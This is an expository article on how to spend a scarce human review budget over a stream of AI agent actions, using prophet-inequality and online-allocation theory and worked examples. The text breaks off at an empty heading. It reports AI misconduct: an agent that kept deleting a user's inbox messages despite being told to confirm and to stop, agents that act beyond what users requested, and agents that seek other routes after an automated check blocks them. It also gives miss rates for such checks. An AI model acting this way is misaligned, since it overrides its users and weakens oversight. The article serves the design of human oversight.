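# Spending a limited human review budget across a stream of AI agent actions

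## More agent actions than people can check

An AI agent is a program, built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by acting on other systems, such as by running commands, editing files, sending messages or spending money. With many agents, the surrounding software pauses before certain actions and asks a person to approve, change or stop them. Each of these checks is called a review. Reviews are scarce because agents produce actions faster than people can meaningfully read them (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a developer who uses the coding agent Claude Code faces dozens or hundreds of approval decisions a day.

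*The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, argues from fieldwork in a biology laboratory that agents lose much of their practical value if users must review every action. Leaving actions unchecked is also risky. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. So somebody has to choose which actions a person will see while the actions are still arriving. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls this "a budgeted online decision", where "online" means that each choice is made before the next action is seen.

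### The decision, one action at a time

Over a period such as a working day, T actions arrive in sequence, and people have time for at most B reviews. B, the review budget, is usually far smaller than T, and it may be counted in reviewer minutes instead of reviews. When action t arrives, the software computes a risk score that estimates how harmful the action may be. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), for instance, scores coding-agent actions from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for the clear cases and a language model for the rest. Actions that score below a cut-off run without review, and the others go to a person.

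The quantity that matters lies behind the score. The value of a review, vₜ, is the expected harm that reviewing action t averts, compared with letting it through. Write xₜ = 1 if the action goes to a person and xₜ = 0 if it runs unreviewed. The task is then to

maximise v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + v_T·x_T, subject to x₁ + x₂ + … + x_T ≤ B,

where each xₜ may depend only on what has arrived by time t.

A cut-off on the score does not by itself keep reviews within the budget B. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that a false-alarm rate of 1% produces one needless review in 100 harmless actions and 10,000 in a million. The same cut-off can leave reviewers idle in a quiet week and give them more than they can check in a busy one.

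Both choices are final, because a team cannot recover reviewer time or stop an action that has already run. A developer can restore an edited file from version history, but nobody can recall a leaked password, and a payment may be just as hard to get back. Businesses have long faced similarly final choices. *The Best of Many Worlds* (Balseiro, Lu and Mirrokni, 2020) covers the general case, in which requests arrive one at a time and each may use up some of a limited resource. An airline, for example, decides whether to sell a seat at today's fare or hold it for a later passenger who may pay more. A review slot is like the seat, except that the airline knows the fare before it decides, while an agent team knows only a risk score. If reviewers always misjudge some dangerous kind of action, sending it to them prevents no harm, however high its score.

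The timing of the review changes the problem a lot. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes blocking approval, in which execution pauses at checkpoints until a person gives permission. In review after the fact, a person inspects the result or the log once the agent has finished. *READY or Not* (2026) analyses a version of this in which completed results with a high enough signal pass automatically and the rest go to a person. Because the routing happens after the work is complete, it cannot change what the agent did.

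Review is much easier to allocate after the fact, because a reviewer can sort the whole day's actions and check the worst 50 without guessing what will come later. But the harm may already have happened by then. Blocking approval keeps the chance to prevent it, but the agent has to wait, and the reviewer has to choose which actions to check before seeing the rest of the day's. Most of the theory on online allocation addresses this kind of choice, and from here on "review" alone means blocking approval.

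### A day with 1,000 actions

Suppose a team's agents take 1,000 gated actions a day, meaning actions at which the software can pause for permission. The actions come from 20 sessions of 50 actions each, where a session is one run of an agent on one task. People on the team can review 50 actions a day, so T = 1,000 and B = 50. The actions fall into three kinds according to the value of reviewing them, which can be measured in any unit, such as hours of repair work avoided.

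| Kind of action | Number per day | Value of one review | Value of reviewing all | Number among the best 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 0.01 | 9 | 0 |
| Moderate | 90 | 1 | 90 | 40 |
| Severe | 10 | 20 | 200 | 10 |

The best use of 50 reviews is to check all ten severe actions and 40 of the moderate ones, which is worth 10 × 20 + 40 × 1 = 240. Reviewing all 1,000 actions would be worth 299, so a budget that covers 5% of the actions can capture about 80% of the value if it goes to the right ones.

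Picking 50 actions at random captures 5% of the value. On average, the sample contains half a severe action, 4.5 moderate ones and 45 routine ones, worth 10 + 4.5 + 0.45, or about 15. On about six days in ten, it contains no severe actions. Reviewing the first 50 actions of the day does no better on average if severe actions are equally likely at any point in the day. It uses the whole budget on the first session, so if that session is all routine, the day's reviewing is worth 0.5.

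### Three ways to keep score

The figure of 240 is the hindsight optimum, the total value of the best B reviews chosen with the whole stream known. No online policy can beat it, and usually none can match it. Researchers measure a policy's distance from it in two ways.

The competitive ratio is the share of the hindsight optimum that a policy is guaranteed to obtain on any stream in the class under study. Suppose a policy recognises the three kinds of action as they arrive and reviews every moderate or severe one until it has used its 50 reviews. If all 90 moderate actions arrive before the first severe one, the policy obtains 50 out of 240. No ordering of the day's actions gives a lower total, so the policy's competitive ratio over all orderings is 50/240, about 21%.

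Regret is how much less value a policy collects over the whole stream than a stated benchmark does. If the order is random, the same policy runs out of budget about halfway through the valuable actions, after reviewing an average of five severe and 45 moderate ones. It collects a total value of 145, and its regret against the hindsight optimum is 95.

A policy's regret depends on the stated benchmark. Suppose a reviewer can check only one of two actions, which arrive one after the other. Reviewing the first is worth 1. Reviewing the second is worth 20 with probability one in ten, and otherwise nothing. Someone who knows these odds should wait for the second action, which yields 2 on average. Someone who can see the future gets 20 one time in ten and 1 otherwise, which averages 2.9. Waiting therefore has no regret against the best policy that knows the odds, but a regret of 0.9 against hindsight,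 and no policy can eliminate that 0.9 without knowing the future.

Which measure is informative depends on how requests arrive. Balseiro and colleagues show that when requests come independently from one fixed distribution, regret can grow more slowly than T, so the loss per action shrinks towards zero as the stream lengthens. When an adversary arranges the stream, no algorithm can achieve this, and the best it can offer is a guaranteed fraction.

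### What the decision-maker knows beforehand

The results that bear on this problem fall into three families, which differ mainly in the information they take for granted.

Prophet inequalities apply when the decision-maker knows the distributions the values come from. In the classic version, a gambler sees independent random values one after another and must irrevocably take exactly one. The gambler is compared with a prophet who sees all the values in advance. Krengel and Sucheston proved that the gambler can secure at least half of the prophet's expected winnings, and *Prophet Inequalities Require Only a Constant Number of Samples* (2023) builds on this result. A team is in roughly the gambler's position if it knows from months of logs that about one action in a hundred is severe, but doesn't know when the next severe one will come.

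Secretary problems don't assume known distributions. As *Prophet Secretary* (2017) describes them, an adversary picks the values, and the only assumption is that they arrive in uniformly random order. The early part of the stream is therefore a fair sample of the rest. A team with a new agent and no logs might use this model if it believes severe actions are as likely early in the day as late.

A problem's name does not always show what information the decision-maker is assumed to have. *Uniformly Bounded Regret in the Multi-Secretary Problem* (Arlotto and Gurvich, 2017) belongs with the prophet inequalities by its assumptions, despite its title. It studies n candidates, at most k hires, and final decisions, with abilities drawn independently from a known distribution with finitely many values. The benchmark is the k best candidates in hindsight. With n = 1,000, k = 50 and three possible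 values, this is very nearly the day described above, except that it leaves out the links between actions in the same session.

In both of those families, the decision-maker sees an item's value when it arrives. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) drops that assumption. A learner repeatedly picks one of several options and only then observes the reward and the resources consumed, until some resource runs out. The paper's benchmark is the best policy that knows the distributions beforehand, which is the weaker of the two benchmarks in the two-action example. For a review team, the options could be categories of action, such as shell commands, payments and database changes. The team learns what reviewing payments is worth by reviewing some, which uses up reviews it could have given to other categories.

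Real teams don't fit any of the three exactly. They have some information before a review, in the form of a risk score, but unlike the gambler, they don't see the value itself.

### How people choose now

Few people who supervise agents frame the question this way. Turan says that people usually set the approval policy by intuition, and the recent field studies support this.

Anthropic found in its usage data that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of careless review, because most requests are harmless and an alert reviewer of all 1,000 actions in the example might well approve more than 900. The stronger evidence is that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts altogether, which sets the review budget for those sessions to zero. Anthropic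 published these numbers to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had a reason to make manual approval look bad.

Self-reports are consistent with this. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permission requests, 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default. People also roughly rank requests by risk, with 77% saying they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at requests they did not expect. This ranking is sensible, but it doesn't account for how many requests a person can review carefully in a day.

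How closely developers supervise agents seems to depend more on the developer than on the work, which is not what one would expect if scrutiny followed the value of a review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how much autonomy they give agents in 11 activities, from planning to testing. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variance, and differences between activities explained 2.1%. The comparison is coarse, since an activity such as testing contains both trivial and dangerous actions, and 70% of the variance remained unexplained. Developers who reviewed code carefully were not significantly more careful about approving actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Only 20% of developers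 reported logging or auditing agent actions, and a team without a log cannot count T or estimate how often severe actions occur.

Many developers focus on checking an agent's work after it finishes, when checking is most convenient. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them from the authors' own company. These developers rarely watched an agent work and talked mostly about reviewing its output afterwards. To save time, they treated the agent's plan as an accurate record of what it had done, or passing tests as proof that the code was correct.

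Having people set rules in advance does not obviously help. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group first set standing rules (allow, ask or never) for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and each "ask" rule creates an unknown number of future reviews. The participants did not use those reviews well. Of the 148 out-of-scope actions that went through in this group, participants had approved 133 at the prompt.

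Product defaults can be just as rough. When Claude Code's automated check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to proceed, and the software returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. As Anthropic describes them, these limits are the same whether the blocked commands would have overwritten a scratch file or deleted a production database.

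## Putting a value on a review

A rule that treats a scratch file and a production database differently needs an estimate of what each review is worth. For a single action, the estimate is

v = p·c·S·u − (1 − p)·f·G − D.

The probability that the action is harmful is p. Its severity, S, is the damage it does if it runs and nobody repairs it. The share of that damage that nobody can undo later is u, with the cost of the repair counted as damage. The reviewer catches a harmful action with probability c, so the first term is the expected harm averted. The other two terms are the losses from reviewing. The reviewer stops a good action with probability f, which loses G, and the pause loses D whatever the reviewer decides.

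An agent that can do other work while it waits loses less from a delay, so reviews of two equally dangerous actions can differ in value. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, with separate penalties for each period a task stays unfinished, each notification and each answer. The first two belong in D, but the reviewer's minutes don't, because the budget B already limits them and D would count them twice. The paper also proves that when several questions wait for one person, no ranking computed task by task is optimal, so any formula that values actions one at a time is an approximation.

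### Two actions compared

Suppose an agent proposes to rewrite a build configuration that the team keeps under version control. There is a 30% chance that the change breaks the build. Leaving the build broken would waste 40 hours of work, but reverting the change takes two. Another agent proposes to email a file of customer records to a contractor. The address is probably right, but if it is wrong, nobody can recall the file.

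| | Configuration change | Customer records |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm (p) | 30% | 2% |
| Severity in hours (S) | 40 | 200 |
| Share that nobody can undo (u) | 5% | 100% |
| Chance that the reviewer catches it (c) | 80% | 50% |
| Chance of stopping a good action (f) | 5% | 5% |
| Cost of stopping a good action, in hours (G) | 2 | 10 |
| Cost of the pause, in hours (D) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **Value of a review, in hours (v)** | **0.36** | **1.46** |

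The configuration change is 15 times as likely to be harmful as the email, and its expected damage before repair is three times as large, at 12 hours against 4. Once repair is counted, however, reviewing the email is worth about four times as much as reviewing the configuration change, even though the reviewer misses half of the wrong addresses.

The inputs are hard to get. Severity scales are common, but their grades only rank harms. Anthropic, for instance, graded harm in Claude Code sessions from 0, for a reversible change to local files, to 10, for irreversible damage across a company. Something like deleting rows from a production database was a 7. A 10 may be a thousand times as bad as a 7, so a team has to convert each grade into hours or money before multiplying it by a probability.

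One shortcut is to ask a language model for a single overall verdict on whether an action needs approval. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on pairs of scenarios designed to differ in one feature. Making the action irreversible lowered the rate at which models chose to go ahead by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. Raising the stakes lowered it by 0 to 65 points, and the model that agreed most often with the human annotators did not respond to the stakes at all. These figures are rough because 13 of the 24 pairs on stakes and reversibility also differed in some other way. But three of the models followed explicit written rules almost perfectly when given them. It therefore seems safer to have a model sort actions into classes of severity and reversibility with written definitions, and to do the arithmetic separately.

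### Why uncertainty is a poor guide

A review has value only if it can change what happens to the action, so uncertainty is the wrong quantity to rank actions by. Many escalation rules nonetheless send an action to a person when the agent is unsure. For example, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends escalating whenever the estimated probability of success falls below a cut-off.

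Suppose the software can either run an unreviewed action or block it, and let L = S·u be the lasting harm. The expected loss is p·L from running the action and (1 − p)·G from blocking it, so running has the lower expected loss when p is below G/(G + L). A review has value only if the reviewer's answer can move p across that threshold.

An agent wants to delete some temporary files, and uncertainty is at its maximum because there is a 50% chance that somebody still needs them. Recreating the files takes 0.1 hours and blocking the agent wastes an hour, so blocking is better only if p is above a line of 91%. If a reviewer who objects to 80% of harmful deletions and 20% of harmless ones objects to this one, p rises to 80%, and running the action is still better. The email to the contractor is far less uncertain, with p at 2%, but its line is at 4.8% and an objection raises p to 17%, so a review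 can change the decision.

*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) turns this into a score called boundary regret, which is the loss from sticking with the original decision after hearing the reviewer's answer. The paper proves that the expected value of this score equals the value of consulting the reviewer. In the email example, the reviewer objects 5.9% of the time, and ignoring an objection would lose 25.6 hours on average. The product is 1.51 hours, and subtracting the loss from the pause gives the table's 1.46. When p starts above the line, the software should block the action by default, and a review is worth only what it saves by releasing good actions.

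### A test with scarce reviews

Shah and colleagues tested the score on chest X-rays. A classifier labeled 500 images for five conditions, and five radiologists provided the human opinions, giving 25 reader-condition pairs. The majority vote of the other four radiologists served as the correct answer. Each method ranked the images without using the reader's answer and sent the top 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% for review.

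The boundary-regret score predicted how the reader might answer and how much a changed decision would be worth. The main baseline, margin, ranked images by how close the classifier's probability was to the decision threshold, without accounting for the reader. The table shows the gain over no review in points per 100 images. A correct decision earns one point, or five if it avoids the more serious error.

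| Review budget | Equal costs: score / margin | Missed disease five times as costly: score / margin | False alarm five times as costly: score / margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.59 / 3.95 | 5.14 / 4.90 | 0.29 / 0.27 |
| 10% | 8.83 / 7.43 | 9.99 / 9.65 | 0.25 / 0.31 |
| 20% | 16.38 / 14.38 | 19.14 / 18.89 | 0.25 / 0.29 |
| 50% | 33.25 / 27.97 | 41.13 / 41.61 | 0.27 / 0.29 |

When the two errors were weighted equally, the decision line was at 50%, where many of the classifier's predictions lay, and the score did clearly better than margin. At the 10% budget, it beat margin in 24 of the 25 pairings and tied in the other. When missed disease was weighted more heavily, the two methods tied in most pairings at budgets up to 20%, and margin was slightly ahead at 50%. When false alarms were weighted more heavily, the line moved to 83%, few predictions were near it, and there was almost nothing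 to gain. Ranking by the classifier's uncertainty gained nothing in that case. In the middle column, at the 10% budget, it gained 7.68 points, compared with 9.99 for the score.

The score's advantage may be smaller for agents. When Shah and colleagues repeated the test with six classifiers and eight readers, the score's lead nearly vanished (4.07 against 4.03) with equal costs and a 5% budget, the same budget as in the example of 1,000 actions a day. Errors were also common in the X-ray data, where reviewing a random tenth of the images corrected nearly four errors for every ten reviews, whereas most agent actions are harmless. The score must also be fitted to records of how a reader responds to cases with known answers, and few agent teams have such records. Margin needs only a probability and the costs, so it is a more realistic place to start.

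Both methods depend on judging correctly how bad each error is. Ranking images as if both errors were equally bad, when missing disease was really five times as bad, selected none of the images that should have been chosen at budgets of 5%, 10% and 20%.

### What an automatic check leaves for people

Many agent actions now go through an automatic check, so reviewing them is worth only what it adds to that check. If 1% of some kind of action is harmful and the check misses 17% of the harmful ones, only about 0.17% of the actions that pass are harmful. The reviewer may also be less likely to catch these, because people and software can miss the same things. In Anthropic's trial with planted dangerous commands, testers stopped 143 of them, but the check would have missed only six of those.

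That result probably understates what a person can add in real use. The 17% comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which reports how the check performed on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it, for instance by treating "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a shared code history. The user knows what they meant, so a review that asks them whether they agreed to the action could catch these errors.

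An automatic check also changes which actions reach people. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 ran inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent needs no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. The agent found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

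The check had already blocked those three actions. Anything harmful that it missed is among the 713 approvals or inside the sandbox, and no person reviews either. Reviewing a blocked action can only correct a false alarm, and false alarms often do little harm, since Anthropic says they usually lead to just one retry by the agent. A team that reviews only what its check escalates may therefore use its whole review budget on the least valuable cases.

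Anthropic's figures suggest that a better place to look is among the actions its check first flags and then clears. The check has a fast first stage that flags anything doubtful and a slower second stage that clears most of the flags. The first stage flags 8.5% of harmless calls, and the second reduces that to 0.4%. The first stage alone misses 6.6% of the actions that overstep, while the two together miss 17%. The actions flagged and then cleared therefore include about 8% of harmless traffic but roughly three-fifths of the misses. That fraction is uncertain because there are only 52 cases, but it suggests that misses are much more common among these actions than among the other approved ones.

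### What a risk score can and cannot do

The formula requires p to be a probability, but many risk scores are not probabilities. A score is calibrated if, among actions scored at 20%, about 20% turn out to be harmful. A score is monotone, which is a weaker property, if a higher score always means a higher probability of harm. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a language model to rate the risk of agent actions from 1 to 10, and cautions that the ratings are better for comparing actions than as absolute measures of risk.

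A monotone score is enough when the actions differ only in how likely they are to be harmful. For example, if a team's agents run similar shell commands in one test environment, the 50 actions with the highest scores are also the 50 most worth reviewing. The score is not enough when actions also differ in severity or in the time lost to reviewing or wrongly stopping them. Suppose the configuration change scores 80 and the customer email scores 30. Those scores could correspond to harm probabilities of 30% and 2%, in which case reviewing the email is more valuable. They could equally correspond to 30% and 0.2%, in which case reviewing the email is worth −0.35 hours, because wrongly stopping good emails loses more time than the review saves.

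Calibration turns scores into probabilities by fitting a curve to labelled examples. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models as content moderators and found them all overconfident. Adjusting one number per model, called a temperature, cut the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The adjustment left the order of the confidence scores unchanged, so it could not fix a bad ranking. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) achieved a similar reduction, by a factor of about 6.5, for a score of agents' plans, though on a small synthetic dataset.

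A curve fitted in one setting may fail in another. About half of Hu's test items were harmful, and the guard model in *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) uses a probability formula that assumes safe and unsafe texts are equally common. If only 1% of a team's actions are harmful, a 90% reading from that formula means a real probability of about 8%. The relationship between score and risk can also reverse. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) fits a separate curve for each domain because coding agents tend to fail through risky activity, while customer-service agents can fail by doing too little. In customer service, a higher activity score can therefore mean a lower chance of failure, so a single ranking across both domains would get even the order of risk wrong.

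Errors of this kind can misdirect many reviews. In one simulation, Shah and colleagues multiplied or divided the odds behind the software's initial estimate by about 2.7, and roughly half of the worthless reviews then appeared to have value.

Some scores also rank actions too poorly for any allocation rule to compensate. In *STARS*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) scored the calls that agents make to add-on tools and measured what share of the high-risk calls fell in the top-scoring tenth. Their combined score placed 11.8% of them there for familiar kinds of attack and 15.2% for an unfamiliar kind, compared with 10% for random selection.

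When probability estimates are doubtful, a system can use a cautious bound instead of the best estimate. In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, Wang, Xie and colleagues let a system act alone only when a lower bound on its chance of being right clears a threshold. On the datasets where it acted alone, it made 9% to 12% of the errors its users had agreed to tolerate. That is reassuring for safety, but it suggests that the system sent people more cases than necessary, which is a problem when reviews are scarce.

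### Actions that people must always review

For the most severe actions, no team is likely to have a usable estimate of p, the probability that an action is harmful. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 actions of some kind are harmful, a team would have to check about 30,000 of them and find none harmful. At 50 reviews a day, that would take 600 days. If a harmful action would cause 100,000 hours of damage, the expected loss is ten hours when p is one in 10,000 and one hour when p is one in 100,000.

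Organisations therefore often require approval for whole classes of action. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) gives examples such as permanently blocking a bank account, restarting a safety-critical industrial process and approving a high-value payment. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls for sending every irreversible action to a person, however confident the agent is.

Mandatory reviews come out of the budget first. If M of the day's T actions require review, the team has B − M reviews left for the other T − M actions. Anthropic classified 0.8% of nearly a million agent actions as irreversible. At that rate, a day of 1,000 actions has about eight, and reviewing them all would leave 42 of the 50 reviews. The number varies from day to day, but if such actions arrive independently, a reserve of 15 reviews is enough on about 99 days in 100.

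The share of actions that are irreversible also depends heavily on the agent's work. Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible, so an agent that answers customer mail could use up all 50 reviews before noon. Its team would then have to review a narrower class of actions, add reviewers or let actions wait. The team can also ban some actions outright, which uses no reviews. Claude Code's automatic check, for example, is designed never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside party.

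A mandatory-review class that is too broad displaces more valuable reviews. Suppose a rule requires the team to review 20 of the routine actions in the example day, all of them harmless-looking emails. The team can then review the ten severe actions, the 20 emails and only 20 of the moderate actions, so the day's total falls from 240 to about 220. The rule is worth that loss only if the team has reason to think that some of those emails are much more dangerous than their scores indicate.

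## Setting a threshold when past traffic predicts the future

A team that has run the same agents for months has a log of the actions they proposed, and may reasonably expect tomorrow's actions to look like last month's. Suppose each action's value is an independent draw from one known distribution, and the team knows how many actions are still to come. In the running example, each action is routine with probability 90%, moderate with probability 9% and severe with probability 1%, so the daily counts vary around 900, 90 and 10. A computer can then calculate the best possible policy exactly.

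### The exact rule

Let Vₜ(b) be the expected value that the best policy collects from action t onwards when b reviews are left. If the team reviews action t, it gains vₜ and goes on with b − 1 reviews. If it lets the action run, it goes on with b. The better choice is worth the larger of the two totals, so averaging over the possible values of vₜ gives

Vₜ(b) = E[max(vₜ + Vₜ₊₁(b − 1), Vₜ₊₁(b))].

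V is zero after the last action and whenever b is zero, so the computer can start at the end of the day and work backwards. With 1,000 actions and 50 reviews there are only 50,000 entries to fill in. Arlotto and Gurvich set out this recursion for their hiring problem, and it implies that the team should review action t when

vₜ ≥ Vₜ₊₁(b) − Vₜ₊₁(b − 1).

The right-hand side is the shadow price, the future value that the team gives up by having one review fewer. It depends on how many actions and reviews are left, but not on how much value the team has already collected. The recursion also works with estimates of each action's harm, provided they are right on average, because the rule compares averages.

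If the team has one review left and one action still to come, keeping the review is worth the average value of an action, 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.299. With two to come, the team would review the first if it were moderate or severe and otherwise keep the review for the second, which makes the review worth 0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × 20 + 0.9 × 0.299 = 0.559. The value rises to 0.793 with three to come and 1.004 with four. With four or more actions to come, the team should therefore not use its last review on a moderate action, which is worth only 1, even though the chance of a severe action among the next four is only about 4%.

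| Actions still to come | Shadow price with one review left | Shadow price with two reviews left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.299 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.559 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 0.793 | 0.091 |
| 4 | 1.004 | 0.161 |
| 20 | 3.826 | 0.986 |
| 21 | 3.987 | 1.016 |

The team can use a review much more freely when it has two left instead of one. With two left, it should pass over a moderate action only if at least 21 more actions are coming.

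Arlotto and Gurvich also give a shortcut that needs no table, the Budget-Ratio policy. The team divides the reviews left by the actions left and compares the result with fixed cut-offs. In the example, severe actions make up 1% of traffic, and severe and moderate actions together make up 10%. The first cut-off is halfway between these, at 5.5%, and the second is halfway between 10% and 100%, at 55%. Below 5.5% the team reviews only severe actions, from 5.5% to 55% it also reviews moderate ones, and above 55% it reviews everything. The day starts with 50 reviews for 1,000 actions, or 5%, so the team skips moderate actions for roughly the first 110 actions, until the ratio reaches 5.5%. After that the ratio tends to stay close to the cut-off, because reviewing moderate actions lowers it and skipping them raises it.

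This policy's regret against the hindsight optimum stays below a constant, however long the stream and whatever the budget. Arlotto and Gurvich prove that the regret of policies that fix their choices in advance generally grows like the square root of the number of actions, because these policies can't switch to reviewing fewer actions when an unusually busy morning uses up the reviews.

*Dynamic Resource Allocation* (2022) notes that the constant may scale with one over the probability of the rarest class, so it may be large when some class of action is very rare. In the example that Arlotto and Gurvich use to show that such growth can happen, the rare class has the middle value and sits just where the budget runs out. The policy has to set early on how many of that class to accept, before it is clear whether enough of the highest class will arrive to use up the budget. A rare class at the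 top, such as the most severe actions, is easier to handle because the team reviews those actions whenever it has a review left.

### One fixed threshold

Many teams will prefer a fixed threshold because they can put it in a configuration file and explain it to an auditor. It also has a guarantee, called the prophet inequality, that holds when the actions come from different distributions and arrive in any order. The proof for one review is short. Chawla, Devanur and Lykouris (2020), in *Static pricing for multi-unit prophet inequalities*, credit it to Samuel-Cahn.

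Let M be the largest of the n values, and let τ be a threshold that M exceeds with probability one half. The reviewer reviews the first action whose value exceeds τ. That action is worth τ plus its excess over τ.

- The team uses its review half the time, so the τ part contributes τ/2 on average.
- The team still has its review when action t arrives unless an earlier value exceeded τ, which happens at most half the time. Earlier values are independent of vₜ, so action t contributes an excess of at least ½E[(vₜ − τ)⁺], where (x)⁺ is x if x is positive and zero otherwise.

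The policy therefore collects at least ½(τ + Σ E[(vₜ − τ)⁺]). M is at most τ plus the sum of all the excesses, so the quantity in the outer parentheses is at least E[M], and the policy collects at least half of what the prophet does.

Independence matters only in the second step, but without it the guarantee can collapse. *Threshold Dynamics and Correlated Prophet Inequalities* (Correa, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) shows this for values that share an unknown scale.

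No policy can guarantee more than half the prophet's average value. *The Prophet Inequality Can Be Solved Optimally with a Single Set* (Wang, 2018) gives the standard example. With numbers filled in, the first action is certainly worth 1, and the second is worth 1,000 with probability one in 1,000 and otherwise nothing. Either choice is worth 1 on average, but the prophet averages 1.999.

The loss here comes from the order. If the long shot came first, the team could check its value, take it if it was high and fall back on the sure action otherwise, as the prophet does. A team that schedules its agents' jobs has some control over the order. Peng and Tang (2026), in *Order-selection Prophet Inequality (Almost) Goes I.I.D*, prove that a gambler who may choose the order can secure just over 0.745 of the prophet's winnings. That is almost the best possible ratio, about 0.74544, for values that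 all come from one distribution, where order makes no difference.

These are worst cases, and the same rules often do much better. In a 50-action session from the running example, with a single review to spend, the prophet averages 8.50 and the exact rule 8.04. The session has about a 39% chance of containing a severe action, so the median of M is 1, and many actions tie with that threshold. To use its review exactly half the time, the team has to review every severe action and a randomly chosen 4% of the moderate ones, which yields 7.40. Half the expected maximum, 4.25, is another valid threshold. With it, the team waits for a severe action and averages 7.90. Correa and colleagues show that any threshold from the median to half the expected maximum guarantees half the prophet's average, so a team can replay its log and pick whichever does best.

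The guarantee also holds only on average. *Prophet Inequalities via the Expected Competitive Ratio* (Ezra, Leonardi and colleagues, 2022) describes a sure value of 1 followed by a gamble with a slightly higher expected value. If the gamble pays 102 with probability 1%, half the expected maximum is 1.005, so a team using that threshold turns down the sure value and ends up with nothing 99 times in 100. That may be acceptable over hundreds of sessions, since the average is a little higher, but it is harder to defend to someone whose files the agent deleted while the team was saving its review.

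### From one review to fifty

With k reviews, two quantities replace the single half in the proof: the expected share of the reviews that the team uses, and the probability that at least one review is left at the end. The share multiplies the τ part of the value and the probability multiplies the excess, so a fixed threshold guarantees at least the smaller of the two. Raising the threshold lowers the share and raises the probability, so Chawla and colleagues pick the threshold at which they are equal. The guarantee is then one half with one review, and 0.585, 0.630, 0.660, 0.682 and 0.698 with two to six reviews. Solving their equation for 50 reviews gives about 0.85.

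The policy in *Bayesian Combinatorial Auctions* (Alaei, 2011) sets a threshold that k actions are expected to exceed, then randomly skips some of the actions above it. This keeps reviews in reserve, so every action above the threshold, early or late, has at least a 1 − 1/√(k + 3) chance of being reviewed, or about 0.86 for 50 reviews. The policy also collects at least that share of the prophet's total.

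The guarantees are higher still when all values come from one distribution. *Splitting Guarantees for Prophet Inequalities via Nonlinear Systems* (2024) cites a bound of 1 − kᵏe⁻ᵏ/k! for k choices. In *Prophet Inequalities*, Molina, Gast and colleagues (2024) derive an equivalent formula and show that it is essentially the best guarantee a fixed threshold can give for long streams.

| Reviews | Different distributions, fixed threshold | Different distributions, random skipping | One distribution, fixed threshold |
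|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

*Tight Guarantees for Multi-unit Prophet Inequalities and Online Stochastic Knapsack* (2021) improves on Alaei's bound for every k above one. *Multi-Unit Combinatorial Prophet Inequalities* (2025) describes how to compute the exact limit for fixed thresholds when the distributions differ.

The guarantee improves as the budget grows because random variation becomes smaller relative to the budget. If a threshold lets through 50 actions a day on average, the actual number typically varies by about seven, or 14%. If it lets through 5,000, the number varies by about 70, or 1.4%. One early mistake can also use up the entire budget of a team with a single review, but only a fiftieth of the budget of a team with 50.

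This is a reason to pool reviews. If ten reviewers each have five reviews for their own group of agents, each group has a guarantee of 0.68. If they share one queue and 50 reviews, the guarantee is 0.85. Reviewers who know their own agents may catch more, which could outweigh the difference.

The one-distribution column leaves out policies that change their threshold over the day, which raise the ratio for a single choice from 0.63 to 0.745. Molina and colleagues show that the ratio rises to 0.966 if the benchmark is the average of the two best values instead of the best one, so the hard cases are those in which the best value is far above the second best. They consider such heavy-tailed cases uncommon in practice, but harm from agents may be an exception, since one deleted database can do more harm than everything else that happens in a month.

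### Handling ties

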